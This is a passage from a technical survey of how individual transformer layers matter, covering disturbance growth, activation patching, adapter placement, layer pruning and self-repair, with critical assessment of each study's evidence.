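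Real layers are less uniform. *MSign* (2026), which studies unstable training, points out that the product of several Jacobians can be much smaller than their separate sizes suggest. Suppose one layer doubles a disturbance in the first entry of the hidden state and halves it in the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together, the two layers leave every disturbance at its original size. Growth compounds only if the directions one layer enlarges line up with those the next layer enlarges.

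Some layers also cancel part of what the previous layer added to the residual stream. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the contributions of neighbouring layers. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution partly opposed the previous one, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and did not appear in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

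They then examined the Jacobian of the opposing layer in Llama 3.1 8B along the fifty directions in which the previous layer's contribution was strongest, which together accounted for at least 15 percent of that contribution's variance. The eigenvalues, which give the layer's response along each direction, clustered near −1 and near 0.5. Because this response is added to the disturbance, the same layer can shrink a disturbance of size 1 to $1 - 1 = 0$ along some directions and enlarge it to $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$ along others. These figures are approximate because the calculation uses a symmetrised Jacobian.

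Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, found that the attention and feed-forward networks in a layer expand disturbances, while normalisation and residual connections counteract the expansion. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026), disturbances of size 0.1 grew at different rates depending on their direction. At a size of $10^{-10}$, direction hardly mattered, probably because rounding errors dominated. Because growth depends on the disturbance as well as the depth, we can't correct a layer profile by dividing each score by a fixed growth factor.

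### Dividing by the effect on easy tokens

Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening Dormant Experts*, try to remove this bias without measuring the growth directly. They study mixture-of-experts models, which, like Mixtral, run only a few of each layer's experts for each token. They aim to run more experts in the layers that hold factual knowledge and fewer in the others, keeping total compute the same, so they need a knowledge score for each layer.

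They first run the model on 1,000 tokens of ordinary web text and record the loss on each, which is high when the model gave the actual token a low probability. The tenth of the tokens with the highest loss form the "hard" group, which they take to require rare knowledge. The tenth with the lowest loss form the "easy" group, which they take to require mostly common syntax. Then they enlarge the output of one layer by 10 percent and measure the average rise in loss, $S_l$, on each group. The layer's score is the ratio

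$$R_l = \frac{S_l(\text{hard})}{S_l(\text{easy}) + \epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-6}$$

Hu and colleagues use the product of Jacobians to show that the layers after layer $l$ can enlarge a disturbance by at most a product of factors greater than 1. They treat this product as layer $l$'s depth bias, $\beta_l$. They assume that easy tokens have the same small underlying sensitivity $c$ at every layer, so $S_l(\text{easy}) \approx \beta_l c$. They also assume that hard tokens have an underlying sensitivity $\kappa_l$ that reflects how much they rely on knowledge in layer $l$, so $S_l(\text{hard}) \approx \beta_l \kappa_l$. Dividing the hard-token sensitivity by the easy-token sensitivity cancels $\beta_l$ and leaves approximately $\kappa_l / c$.

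With the growth factors from the 32-layer example, invented losses could look like this:

| | Growth factor | Rise in loss, hard tokens | Rise in loss, easy tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 17 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 2 |
| Layer 27 | 1.6 | 0.08 | 0.016 | 5 |

By the raw scores, layer 2 matters about four times as much to hard tokens as layer 27. The ratio reverses the order.

The cancellation works only if the growth is the same for hard and easy tokens. The derivation gives only an upper limit on growth, and actual growth can vary from token to token. Patrawala and colleagues counted how often a layer clearly opposed the previous one at different tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. The average was 12.4 times for a line break and 7.6 for "sustainability". If hard and easy tokens differ in this way, part of the depth bias remains in the ratio.

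A token's loss is also a rough guide to whether predicting it requires knowledge. After "The capital of France is", a capable model gives "Paris" a high probability, so the token falls in the easy group even though predicting it uses a fact stored in the weights. An unknown person's surname on a web page has a high loss, but the model may have no knowledge that would help predict it. A layer that handles essential syntax can also get a low ratio because easy tokens depend on it, whatever facts it stores.

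When Hu and colleagues distributed experts across the layers of Qwen-3-30B-A3B in proportion to this ratio, the average of six factuality scores rose from 48.01 to 48.42. A separate method for choosing experts within each layer raised it to 49.27, and combining the two raised it to 49.95. Hu and colleagues conclude from the first result that factual recall requires depth, but a gain of 0.41 points with no error estimate is weak evidence for that. They also don't compare the ratio with raw sensitivity or with a simple rule that gives deep layers more experts, and they don't show how the ratio varies across layers. The correction addresses a real bias, but the experiments don't establish that it finds the layers where facts are stored.

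### Regions where small disturbances have little effect

The product of Jacobians describes small disturbances, whose effect is proportional to their size. Larger ones can behave quite differently. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved a hidden state gradually from one prompt's value to another's. One of their pairs was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". They saved the hidden state at the last token after the first layer, $A$ for one prompt and $B$ for the other, and replaced $A$ with

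$$A + \alpha(B - A)$$

for 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For each value, they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final hidden state had moved.

With dissimilar prompts such as these, the final state barely moved at first, then changed abruptly and barely moved again. With similar prompts, such as ones about "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the final state changed steadily. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the space of hidden states contains stable regions separated by sharp boundaries, and that small changes within a region make little difference to the output.

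Suppose a boundary lies halfway between the two states. A disturbance that covers 40 percent of the distance has little effect, while one that covers 60 percent almost completely changes the prediction. Two researchers who each tested one of these sizes would disagree about whether the layer is sensitive. This is consistent with the strong growth of tiny disturbances, because a disturbance of $10^{-10}$ can grow a million-fold and still be far too small to change a word.

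Stable regions seem to be a product of training. In models with random weights, the final state changed almost in proportion to $\alpha$. The jump became sharper as training progressed and was sharper in larger OLMo and Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other families, though not in Gemma. In nearly all their experiments, they disturbed the state after the first layer. When they disturbed it after layer 7 in Qwen2-1.5B, the curve was smoother but still had a clear jump. That is too little evidence to establish how the regions change with depth.

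The direction of a disturbance also matters. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes an earlier experiment with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a hidden state from a small set of learned components. Replacing an early hidden state with its imperfect reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than replacing it with a random vector equally far from the original. A layer's response to random noise may therefore be a poor guide to its response to more structured errors.

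### Typing errors and their path through five models

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, corrupted text with six types of error that occur in ordinary text: typos, scanning errors, spacing errors, changes in letter case, speech-like substitutions, and homophones (words that sound the same). The first five affected 5 or 10 percent of characters. Homophones replaced 20 percent of words in the main experiments.

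For each text, they ran the clean and the corrupted version, averaged the hidden states over all tokens after each layer, and computed the layer-wise representation divergence:

$$\mathrm{LRD}(l) = 1 - \cos\big(\bar{h}_l^{\,\text{clean}},\ \bar{h}_l^{\,\text{noisy}}\big)$$

The bars denote averages, which allow comparison of two versions with different numbers of tokens. A divergence of zero means the averages point the same way. For a small angle $\theta$ between them, the divergence is about $\theta^2/2$, so doubling the angle quadruples it.

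Most of the texts came from GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the divergence was large near the input and then shrank. By the last layer it had fallen 21 to 60 percent from its initial value, depending on the model and the corruption. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the divergence was small in the early layers and grew with depth.

The reversals that Patrawala and colleagues found can't explain this division by themselves, because they occur in Gemma, Llama and Mistral but not in Phi. Homophones also don't fit neatly into it. In Qwen2.5-7B, their divergence at the last layer was 40 percent below its initial value, which suggests that the model absorbed the error. But their average divergence over the deepest third of the layers was 2.2 times that over the shallowest third, which suggests that the error accumulated. The divergence must fall and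 then rise again, so each statistic captures only part of the curve.

The ratio of late to early divergence rose with model size. Averaged over the six corruptions, it was 1.59 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.90 in the 7B model and 4.10 in the 14B model. It also rose for each corruption separately. In two Llama models, the ratio was 2.08 at 1 billion parameters and 5.29 at 8 billion.

The largest Qwen model also has 48 layers, while the other two have 28, so the disturbance has more layers over which to grow. We can roughly correct for this by spreading the growth evenly over the layers and converting divergence back into an angle. The angle then grows by about 1.2 percent per layer in the 1.5B model, 2.9 percent in the 7B model and 2.2 percent in the 14B model. Total accumulation rises with size in this family, but growth per layer is highest in the 7B model. All three figures are well below the 10 percent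 in the earlier example.

LRD uses cosine similarity, so a large component shared by both versions could hide some of the divergence. The first token often acquires such a component in an early layer, where attention sinks originate. If the averages include that token, divergence could drop at that layer even if the model corrected nothing. This effect may contribute to the pattern in the Qwen models, where divergence spikes in layers 0 to 3 and then fades. Repeating the measurement without the first token would show whether it does.

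Divergence also predicts poorly which model will fail. On three other types of corruption, Llama-3's divergence at the last layer was about five times that of Phi-3.5. Yet Llama-3 solved 87 to 90 percent of the problems it had solved without corruption, compared with 60 to 72 percent for Phi-3.5.

The comparison is somewhat more useful within a single model. Labiosa and colleagues measured the gap in divergence, in standard deviations, between problems a model failed and problems it still solved. In Phi-3.5, the gap was close to zero up to layer 14 for most corruptions and reached 0.4 to 0.6 near the output (about 0.9 for homophones). The gap was also concentrated in deep layers in the other models. Failures become visible in these layers, but their cause could lie earlier.

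Labiosa and colleagues found that in the two models they tested, Phi-3.5 and Mistral, the divergence profile had almost the same shape for mathematics problems, multiple-choice exam questions and a set of difficult reasoning tasks, with rank correlations above 0.95. They conclude that the profile is a property of the model, not the task. This is the strongest reason not to treat the profile as a map of task knowledge. If tasks that need different knowledge produce nearly the same curve, we can't use its peak to locate the knowledge for any one of them.

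### Divergence compared with patching

The second map uses activation patching. Labiosa and colleagues chose problems that a model solved in clean form but failed after corruption. They ran the model on each corrupted problem, replaced the hidden states after one layer with those from the clean run, and counted how many answers became correct. As a check, they inserted clean states at all layers at once, which should restore nearly every answer. They trusted the patching results for a model only if this check restored at least 80 percent of the answers.

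Phi-3.5 passed with 100 percent and Llama-3 with 90 percent. Gemma-2 reached 60 percent, Qwen2.5-7B 67 percent and Mistral at most 65 percent. The samples were small, with 50 failed problems for Phi-3.5 and 100 for Llama-3. Patching worked best in layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5. In Llama-3, it peaked at layer 1 and stayed useful through layer 8.

The third map shows the benefit of training a small LoRA adapter in the five layers around each position. The table gives the rank correlations between the three maps:

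| Model | Divergence and patching | Divergence and adapter benefit | Patching and adapter benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −0.88 | −0.55 | +0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.72 | +0.63 | −0.64 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.75 | +0.69 | −0.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.39 | +0.09 | +0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.03 | +0.41 | −0.17 |

In both models that passed the check, patching tended to help little at layers with high divergence. Labiosa and colleagues argue that the correlation would be positive if the two methods were noisy measurements of the same thing. That seems right, but a negative correlation doesn't show that either method detects something special about particular layers.

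Patching itself could make recovery decline with depth in any model. Suppose we replace the hidden states of the whole prompt after layer $l$. All later layers then process the prompt exactly as in the clean run, so the first token of the answer is right at any depth. But a mathematics solution has many tokens, and as the model generates them, attention in the first $l$ layers still uses keys and values from the corrupted prompt. The later the patch, the more layers are affected. In a model where divergence rises with depth, the recovery and divergence curves would then slope in opposite directions regardless of where the knowledge was stored.

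Qwen2.5-14B gives some support to this reading. It passed the check with 85 percent. Patching restored an average of 73 percent of the answers in the first third of its layers, 71 percent in the middle third and 42 percent in the last. Patching worked best at layer 23 of 48, so even in this model the results don't clearly favor the earliest layers. Random patches restored 20.5 percent, which makes the size of the effect uncertain.

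The result for Phi-3.5 needs a different explanation. Its divergence and patching recovery are both high near the input, which would normally produce a positive correlation. The correlation could still be −0.88 if divergence spikes in the first few layers, drops sharply and then climbs slowly, because a rank correlation gives no extra weight to the height of the spike. In that case, even a model that absorbs early divergence would accumulate some again over most of its layers.

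The signs of the correlations are informative, but their significance levels probably overstate the evidence. Neighbouring layers have similar scores, and Labiosa and colleagues estimate that each profile contains only three to five independent observations. They still report $p < 0.001$ for both models, using a method that resamples blocks of five layers. But even with five independent observations, chance alone would produce a perfectly matching or perfectly reversed ranking once in 60 tries. The correlations with adapter benefit are weaker still, with different signs in Phi-3.5 and Llama-3, and neither is significant.

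### Where adapters do the most damage

Labiosa and colleagues tested whether the layers where patching can undo an error are also a good place to train a repair. They trained adapters on corrupted problems paired with correct solutions. Each adapter covered four or five neighbouring layers, and they trained each one three times with different random seeds. The table shows the average change in accuracy on corrupted problems, in percentage points, relative to the model without an adapter. Layers are numbered from 0.

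| Layers | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −6.4 | −4.0 |
| 10–14 (Qwen: 8–11) | −5.3 | – | −7.8 |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −2.7 | −3.4 |
| 20–24 (Qwen: 20–23) | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| 27–31 (Qwen: 24–27) | +0.2 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −9.9 | −13.6 |

Most of the adapters made the models worse, and the deepest ones did the least harm. Labiosa and colleagues recommend the deepest layers as the default, whereas LayerTracer recommends training shallow layers. But the best improvement was only 1.1 points, so the table is more useful for avoiding damage than for repairing errors.

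The results support a narrower claim than Labiosa and colleagues' summary, which says that the layers flagged by the diagnostic methods were the worst places for adapters. In Phi-3.5, patching identified layers 1 to 8, but adapters in layers 10 to 14 did much more damage than those in the first ten layers. In Llama-3, layers 5 to 9 looked worst until a second round of training added layers 10 to 14, where accuracy fell by 12.2 points. In Qwen, the researchers selected layers 8 to 11 using two other measures, based on the layer's weights and gradients, which predicted that this would be the best location. Neither patching nor divergence had singled out those layers.

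They attribute the damage to what they call cascade disruption. A patch supplies the exact clean hidden state for one problem, whereas an adapter must learn a single correction and apply it to every input, including clean text that needs none. All later layers then receive altered hidden states. To test this explanation, they compared each adapted model with the original on clean problems. The two were identical before the adapted layers and diverged from there to the output. The total divergence was largest for the earliest adapters.

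Part of that last result arises because the total adds up divergence over all the later layers. An adapter in layers 0 to 4 of a 32-layer model has 27 layers after it, while one in layers 27 to 31 has none. The explanation also fits the accuracy figures poorly. The earliest adapters caused the most disruption, but those in the middle reduced accuracy more. Across the six adapter positions in each model, the correlation between disruption and accuracy change was between −0.43 and −0.66. With only six positions, a correlation of about −0.89 is needed for significance at the 5 percent level.

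The adapters may instead have learned a worse way of solving the problems, and training the middle layers may change a model's behaviour most. Two findings are consistent with this. Adapting all layers reduced accuracy on clean problems by 8 to 14 points, so the harm wasn't limited to corrupted text. In Mistral, every adapter reduced accuracy, by up to 19 points, but when Labiosa and colleagues retrained one with a lower learning rate, its loss disappeared. They therefore excluded Mistral from their conclusions. They also excluded Gemma, because no adapter changed its accuracy by more than 0.7 points. Repeating the comparison at several learning rates in the other three models would show how much of the pattern is due to the layers rather than the learning rate.

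In a control experiment with multiple-choice questions, which need only a short answer, the adapter in layers 10 to 14 of Phi-3.5 lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, and no other adapter had a clear effect. Labiosa and colleagues suggest that the damage accumulates as the model writes a long solution, because every altered token becomes part of the input for the next. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) describes how this could happen. An early error reaches later steps through a product of Jacobians, much as a disturbance passes through the layers, and the total error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In the transformers studied, however, training led to a state where the amplification declined from step to step. Long answers therefore don't necessarily make errors worse, and tests with answers of intermediate length would be needed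 to support Labiosa and colleagues' explanation.

### Gains that came from cutting answers short

In an earlier version of the experiments, the adapters had seemed to work well. One in layers 15 to 19 of Phi-3.5, trained with an extra term meant to keep the hidden states stable, improved accuracy by 7.3 points. Another in layers 24 to 27 of Qwen2.5-7B improved it by 11.6 points.

The evaluation stopped every answer after 100 tokens, before many solutions had reached the final line, and the scoring program treated those solutions as empty. An adapter that made solutions shorter could therefore raise the score even if its answers were less accurate. When Labiosa and colleagues raised the limit to 512 tokens and retested the same trained adapters, the gains became losses of 3.5 and 7.5 points. The extra stability term reduced accuracy by 1.2 to 3.9 points.

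The results in the table come from adapters trained and tested after this correction. In layers 24 to 27 of Qwen, the new adapter improved accuracy by 0.3 points, while the old one had reduced it by 7.5. This gap is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst layers in the whole Qwen comparison, so how an adapter was trained may matter about as much as where it was placed.

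## Removing whole layers

If a model still answers questions after layer 20 is removed, it apparently did not need that layer's weights to answer them. In 2024, researchers removed up to half of the layers of some models with little effect on question answering, and some concluded that deep layers store little knowledge. Later experiments cast doubt on that conclusion, because the result depends on how researchers score the model and how the remaining layers respond.

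### What "removing" a layer means

Papers use "layer ablation" for at least three operations. Suppose the hidden state before a layer is $(6, 2)$, the layer adds $(1, -1)$ on this prompt, and its average addition over many prompts is $(0.8, 0.2)$.

| Operation | What the next layer receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Input plus the layer's addition | (7, 1) |
| Bypass the layer | Input alone | (6, 2) |
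| Replace its output with an average | Input plus the average addition | (6.8, 2.2) |
| Zero the hidden state | Nothing | (0, 0) |

Bypassing a layer removes only what that layer adds to the hidden state. Mean ablation replaces this addition with its average across prompts, so it keeps the part that is the same on every prompt. Zeroing the hidden state also removes what all the earlier layers added. In a model without bias terms, zeroing it at every position would make all later layers output zeros and give every token the same probability. The damage would be identical at every depth, so the profile could not show how layers differ.

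The names of these methods can be misleading. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) uses "zero ablation" to mean setting a layer's weights to zero, rather than the hidden state. The residual stream still carries the input past the layer, so this method bypasses the layer.

The damage from a bypass gives the layer's necessity, as distinct from its plasticity:

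$$N_l = \text{loss without layer } l - \text{loss with layer } l$$

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, measured the effect of removing parts of the last layer of Llama 2 7B. They reported perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so the logarithm of the ratio of two perplexities gives the necessity:

| Removed from the last layer | Perplexity | Necessity (nats) |
|---|---|---|
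| Nothing | 7.60 | – |
| Attention | 7.65 | 0.01 |
| Feed-forward network | 12.35 | 0.49 |
| Both | 13.37 | 0.56 |

Removing two parts of a model together can lower performance by more than the sum of the losses from removing each alone. Necessity scores therefore can't simply be summed, and a group of layers can matter much more than its members' individual scores suggest.

Measuring necessity requires a separate run for every layer. Men and colleagues proposed a cheaper score, block influence, which needs only the hidden states from ordinary runs:

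$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_{l-1} \cdot h_l}{\|h_{l-1}\|\,\|h_l\|}\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens and texts. A layer that leaves the direction of the hidden state unchanged scores zero, and Men and colleagues treat such layers as the best candidates for removal. In their tests, removing layers with higher block influence tended to cause more damage.

However, the score tends to fall with depth even in an untrained model. In the usual transformer design, each layer normalises its input, so at the start of training all layers add vectors of roughly the same length to a residual stream that keeps growing. Suppose each addition has length 1 and is perpendicular to the stream. When the stream has length 1, the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output is $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$, and the block influence is 0.29. After 30 such additions, the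 similarity is about $\sqrt{30/31} \approx 0.98$, and the block influence is 0.016. Men and colleagues give a similar derivation for randomly initialised models. A low score in a deep layer is therefore partly a result of the architecture. Even a small change in the stream's direction can also change which token the model ranks first.

### The pruning results of 2024

Men and colleagues deleted the layers with the lowest block influence and did not retrain the models. They removed 9 of 32 layers from Llama 2 7B and 10 of 40 from the 13B model:

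| Test | 7B, full | 7B, pruned | 13B, full | 13B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 45.4 | 44.0 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 71.6 | 74.7 | 82.4 | 62.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 71.3 | 53.0 | 74.8 | 66.6 |
| XSum (writing a summary) | 19.4 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 17.6 |

The 7B model kept nearly all of its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but lost almost all of its ability to write summaries. In a compressed version of the same model, removing nine layers raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8, a necessity of about 1.6 nats. The MMLU score stayed at 43, so the layers would look useless to anyone who measured only MMLU.

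Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of neighbouring layers from models with 32 to 80 layers. For a block of $n$ layers, they compared the hidden state before and after the block at the last token:

$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos\left(\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+n}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+n}\|}\right)$$

"The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers" (Gromov et al., 2024) removes the block of consecutive layers whose input and output representations have the smallest angular distance, joins the two ends, and trains a LoRA adapter on ordinary web text to repair the mismatch. As the removed block grew, MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat and then dropped abruptly to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The drop came after removing about 45 to 55 percent of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35 percent in Mistral 7B,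 25 percent in Phi-2 and 20 percent in Qwen models.

The blocks with the smallest distances were mostly deep, although the last layer was usually an exception. Deleting the deepest layers before the last one worked about as well after repair training, but poorly without it. Gromov and colleagues concluded that shallow layers are probably critical for storing knowledge and that deep layers matter more for computations such as mathematical reasoning. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy on the mathematics problems of GSM8K and on HellaSwag fell as soon as they removed any layers.

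The flat part of the MMLU curve is good evidence that the model can choose the right option without the deleted weights. But choosing among four answers is easier than producing one, and MMLU tests only some of the knowledge stored in a model. The abrupt drop is harder to interpret, because the pruned model may have lost the facts or only the ability to turn them into the letter of an option. The drop also reflects the combined effect of removing many layers, so it doesn't show that the last layer removed held anything special.

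The dispensable layers are not always deep. Gromov and colleagues found unusually similar hidden states in some shallow blocks of the Qwen models, which may explain why those models failed early. *Void in Language Models* (2025) reports a related pattern in the newer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its method skips layers that seem inactive during a run, and it rarely used several middle layers, especially layers 10 to 13. Skipping them improved results on some tasks.

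### The same removals under different tests

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored each model on MMLU in different ways. Likelihood scoring compares the probabilities the model assigns to the available answers. In generation scoring, the model writes text until it gives an answer.

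Whether the deep layers mattered depended on the scoring method. When the models were scored by likelihood, only removing the earliest layers did serious damage. Removing middle and deep layers also lowered scores substantially when the same models were scored on the answers they generated to the same questions.

One likely reason is that errors accumulate as the model writes. If removing a layer lowered the chance of an acceptable next token from 99.9 to 99 percent, scores on a test that depends on one token would barely change, but the chance of writing 200 tokens without a mistake would fall from 82 to 13 percent. Length can't be the whole explanation, though. Gromov and colleagues also had a pruned model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and accuracy again stayed fairly flat, although it started lower (about 43 percent, versus 69 percent for direct answers).

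Song and colleagues then compared tasks. The table gives the largest falls in accuracy they report, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Model | Scoring | Largest fall | Layers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Likelihood | 0.3 | Early |
| Looking up a value by its key | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Likelihood | 0.8 | First few |
| MathQA | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Likelihood | 0.06 | Early, with some loss in the middle |
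| GSM8K | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Generation | 0.6 or more | Early and middle |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | Generation | Over 0.5 | Several, including 6, 23 and 35 |

Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval sit mainly in shallow layers, while reasoning relies on deeper ones. However, they scored the knowledge and retrieval tasks by likelihood and GSM8K by generation, and their own MMLU experiment shows that this choice can change which layers appear to matter. MathQA tests mathematics by likelihood. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, its largest drop was about a tenth of the largest drop on GSM8K, and they report no strong dependence on deep layers. The two tests also contain different questions, but the comparison gives little reason to attribute the whole difference between GSM8K and the other tasks to reasoning.

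These labels vary between papers. Gromov and colleagues call HellaSwag a reasoning task and cite the decline in performance on it as evidence that deep layers support reasoning. Song and colleagues call it a knowledge task and report that removing a single middle or deep layer hardly affects performance. The results are compatible, because a model may tolerate losing any one deep layer but not several together.

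Another experiment weakly suggests that middle and deep layers hold knowledge too, not just shallow ones. Song and colleagues asked LLaMA-3.1-8B science questions with and without supporting evidence in the prompt. With the evidence, removing layers hurt the model less, especially in the middle and deep layers. This is what we would expect if those layers normally help supply the missing facts. But the evidence could also make the right answer more probable in general, so that the same damage changes fewer answers.

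The importance of layer 35, the last layer in Qwen3-8B, is also hard to interpret. Removing any one of certain attention heads there lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 0.6. Song and colleagues describe these as reasoning heads, but only one feed-forward network follows them before the output, which leaves little room for several further steps of reasoning. The heads may instead help select the next digit or the format of the answer, and an error in either could spoil a solution.

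### Layers that mathematics depends on

Nepal and colleagues compared mathematics with factual recall using generated answers for both. They bypassed each layer of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in turn and tested the models on the mathematics problem sets GSM8K and MATH500, and on TriviaQA, which asks for facts without supporting text.

*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* reports that removing layer 23 of 28 (counting from 0) lowered Qwen's mathematics accuracy most. In Llama, the critical layers were 15 and 18 of 32. Removing these layers lowered accuracy by 60 to 80 percent, and the same layers were critical at every level of difficulty. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drop from removing any layer other than the earliest ones was between 10 and 30 percent. Without the earliest layers, the models could no longer write coherent text. The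 paper therefore describes factual recall as having no critical layers.

Nepal and colleagues repeated the tests on three versions of each base model: one trained to follow instructions, one trained on the output of a stronger model (distillation), and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The critical layers stayed the same, which is fairly strong evidence that later training improved the models without moving the computation to other layers. The base models already had the pattern, so it must have formed during pretraining, but the study did not examine when during pretraining this happened.

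Song and colleagues suggest that distillation spreads reasoning more evenly across layers, though their Llama results only weakly support this. The distilled version was slightly more robust to the removal of deep layers, but it still lost much of its accuracy when early or middle layers were removed, as the original model did.

The role of the critical layers is less clear. In one example, the models had to work out how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly found that she reads 0.4 pages per minute and that it should divide 120 by 0.4, but it gave the result as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama also chose sensible steps but calculated 20/8 as 4 and 480/60 as 96. Both models planned correctly but failed at arithmetic, which suggests that these layers may be needed more for calculation than for reasoning in general,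 though two examples are weak evidence. Scoring the plan and the calculations separately would test this.

The contrast with TriviaQA may also be smaller than it looks, because a mathematics problem takes several steps. If the model gets only 75 percent of steps right after a layer is removed, it loses 25 percent of one-step answers and 76 percent of five-step answers. Both figures fall within the reported ranges. Errors that compound across steps could therefore explain the size of the difference, but they could explain the mathematics peak at layer 23 only if TriviaQA had a smaller peak at the same layer.

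Facts can have particular locations even when the profile for factual recall is flat. If a model stored each fact in exactly one of ten layers, with the facts divided equally among them, removing any one layer would erase a tenth of the facts, and the average would show no critical layer. The profile could look much the same if every fact were spread over all ten layers. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher would need to check whether removing different layers makes the model fail on different questions, which an average over 1,000 questions can't show.

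Nepal and colleagues also investigated why the critical layers matter. They grouped tokens with similar hidden states after each layer and measured how closely each later grouping matched the first layer's. Agreement fell sharply near the critical layers in mathematics but stayed high in TriviaQA. They call this analysis exploratory. It used a single long prompt for each task, and the trivia prompt had less varied tokens, which alone might explain the difference.

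### Self-repair

A small drop can also mean that other parts of the model made up for the missing layer. *The Hydra Effect* found that disabling one attention layer during factual recall caused another layer to compensate. It also found late feed-forward layers that normally reduce the probability of the model's favoured token. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout had not taught it to tolerate missing parts.

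Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of compensation after removing single attention heads from models of several families and sizes. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, and it sometimes exceeded the lost effect.

The normalisation before the output can partly offset the effect of removing a head. Suppose the final hidden state is $(6, 8)$, and the score for "Seattle" is its first entry after normalisation. Dividing by the state's length, 10, gives a score of 0.6. If we remove a head that contributed 3 to the first entry, the state becomes $(3, 8)$, which has a length of 8.54, and the score falls to 0.35. It would have fallen to 0.30 if the length had stayed at 10, but removing the head shortened the vector, so normalisation divides the remaining values by a smaller number.

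The other cause is neurons that partly cancel what a head writes. If a head adds 4 to the score for "Seattle" and a later neuron subtracts 2 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 4. Whole layers may behave similarly, since Patrawala and colleagues found that many layers oppose part of what the previous layer added.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like repair is usually this kind of opposition, already present in the intact model. They studied how four models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the judgement. Instead of deleting these core neurons, they varied the signal gradually, using a scale $\lambda$ that is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when its signal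 is reversed. The contribution of a later component $r$ to the correct judgement followed a nearly straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

$\mathrm{own}_r$ is the contribution that remains when the core signal is absent, and $\gamma_r$ is the strength of the response to that signal. A negative $\gamma_r$ means that the component works against the core. If a backup switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Of the 81 components tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those worked against the core. Ahmad and colleagues had selected components whose weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth, so these proportions may not apply to whole models. They also tested individual components within layers, so the result is only indirect evidence about removing entire layers.

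The same scale shows that setting a component to zero can do more than remove its information. Suppose a neuron has a value of 5 for a true statement and 3 for its false counterpart. Setting it to 4 in both cases would remove the distinction. Zero lies far beyond the value for "false", at $\lambda = -4$ for the true statement and $+4$ for the false one, so zeroing the neuron would push the model towards "false" on both statements.

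A layer can look idle even when no other layer compensates for its removal. If two layers can each supply the same fact and either is enough, removing just one changes nothing, so both have a necessity of zero, but the model fails when both are removed. Zeng and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in removal tests on Qwen3.5-9B.

Some parts of a model may still contribute very little. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that heads with strong attention sinks are common in deep layers and that removing them barely affected accuracy. This could explain part of the redundancy in deep attention layers, but the finding doesn't cover the feed-forward networks beside them.

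### What the second half of the stack does

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured more than the final answer. They bypassed one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and recorded how much the contribution of each later layer changed. If a bar marks the hidden states in the altered run, the relative change at layer $l$ is

$$\frac{\|(h_l - h_{l-1}) - (\bar{h}_l - \bar{h}_{l-1})\|}{\|h_l - h_{l-1}\|}$$

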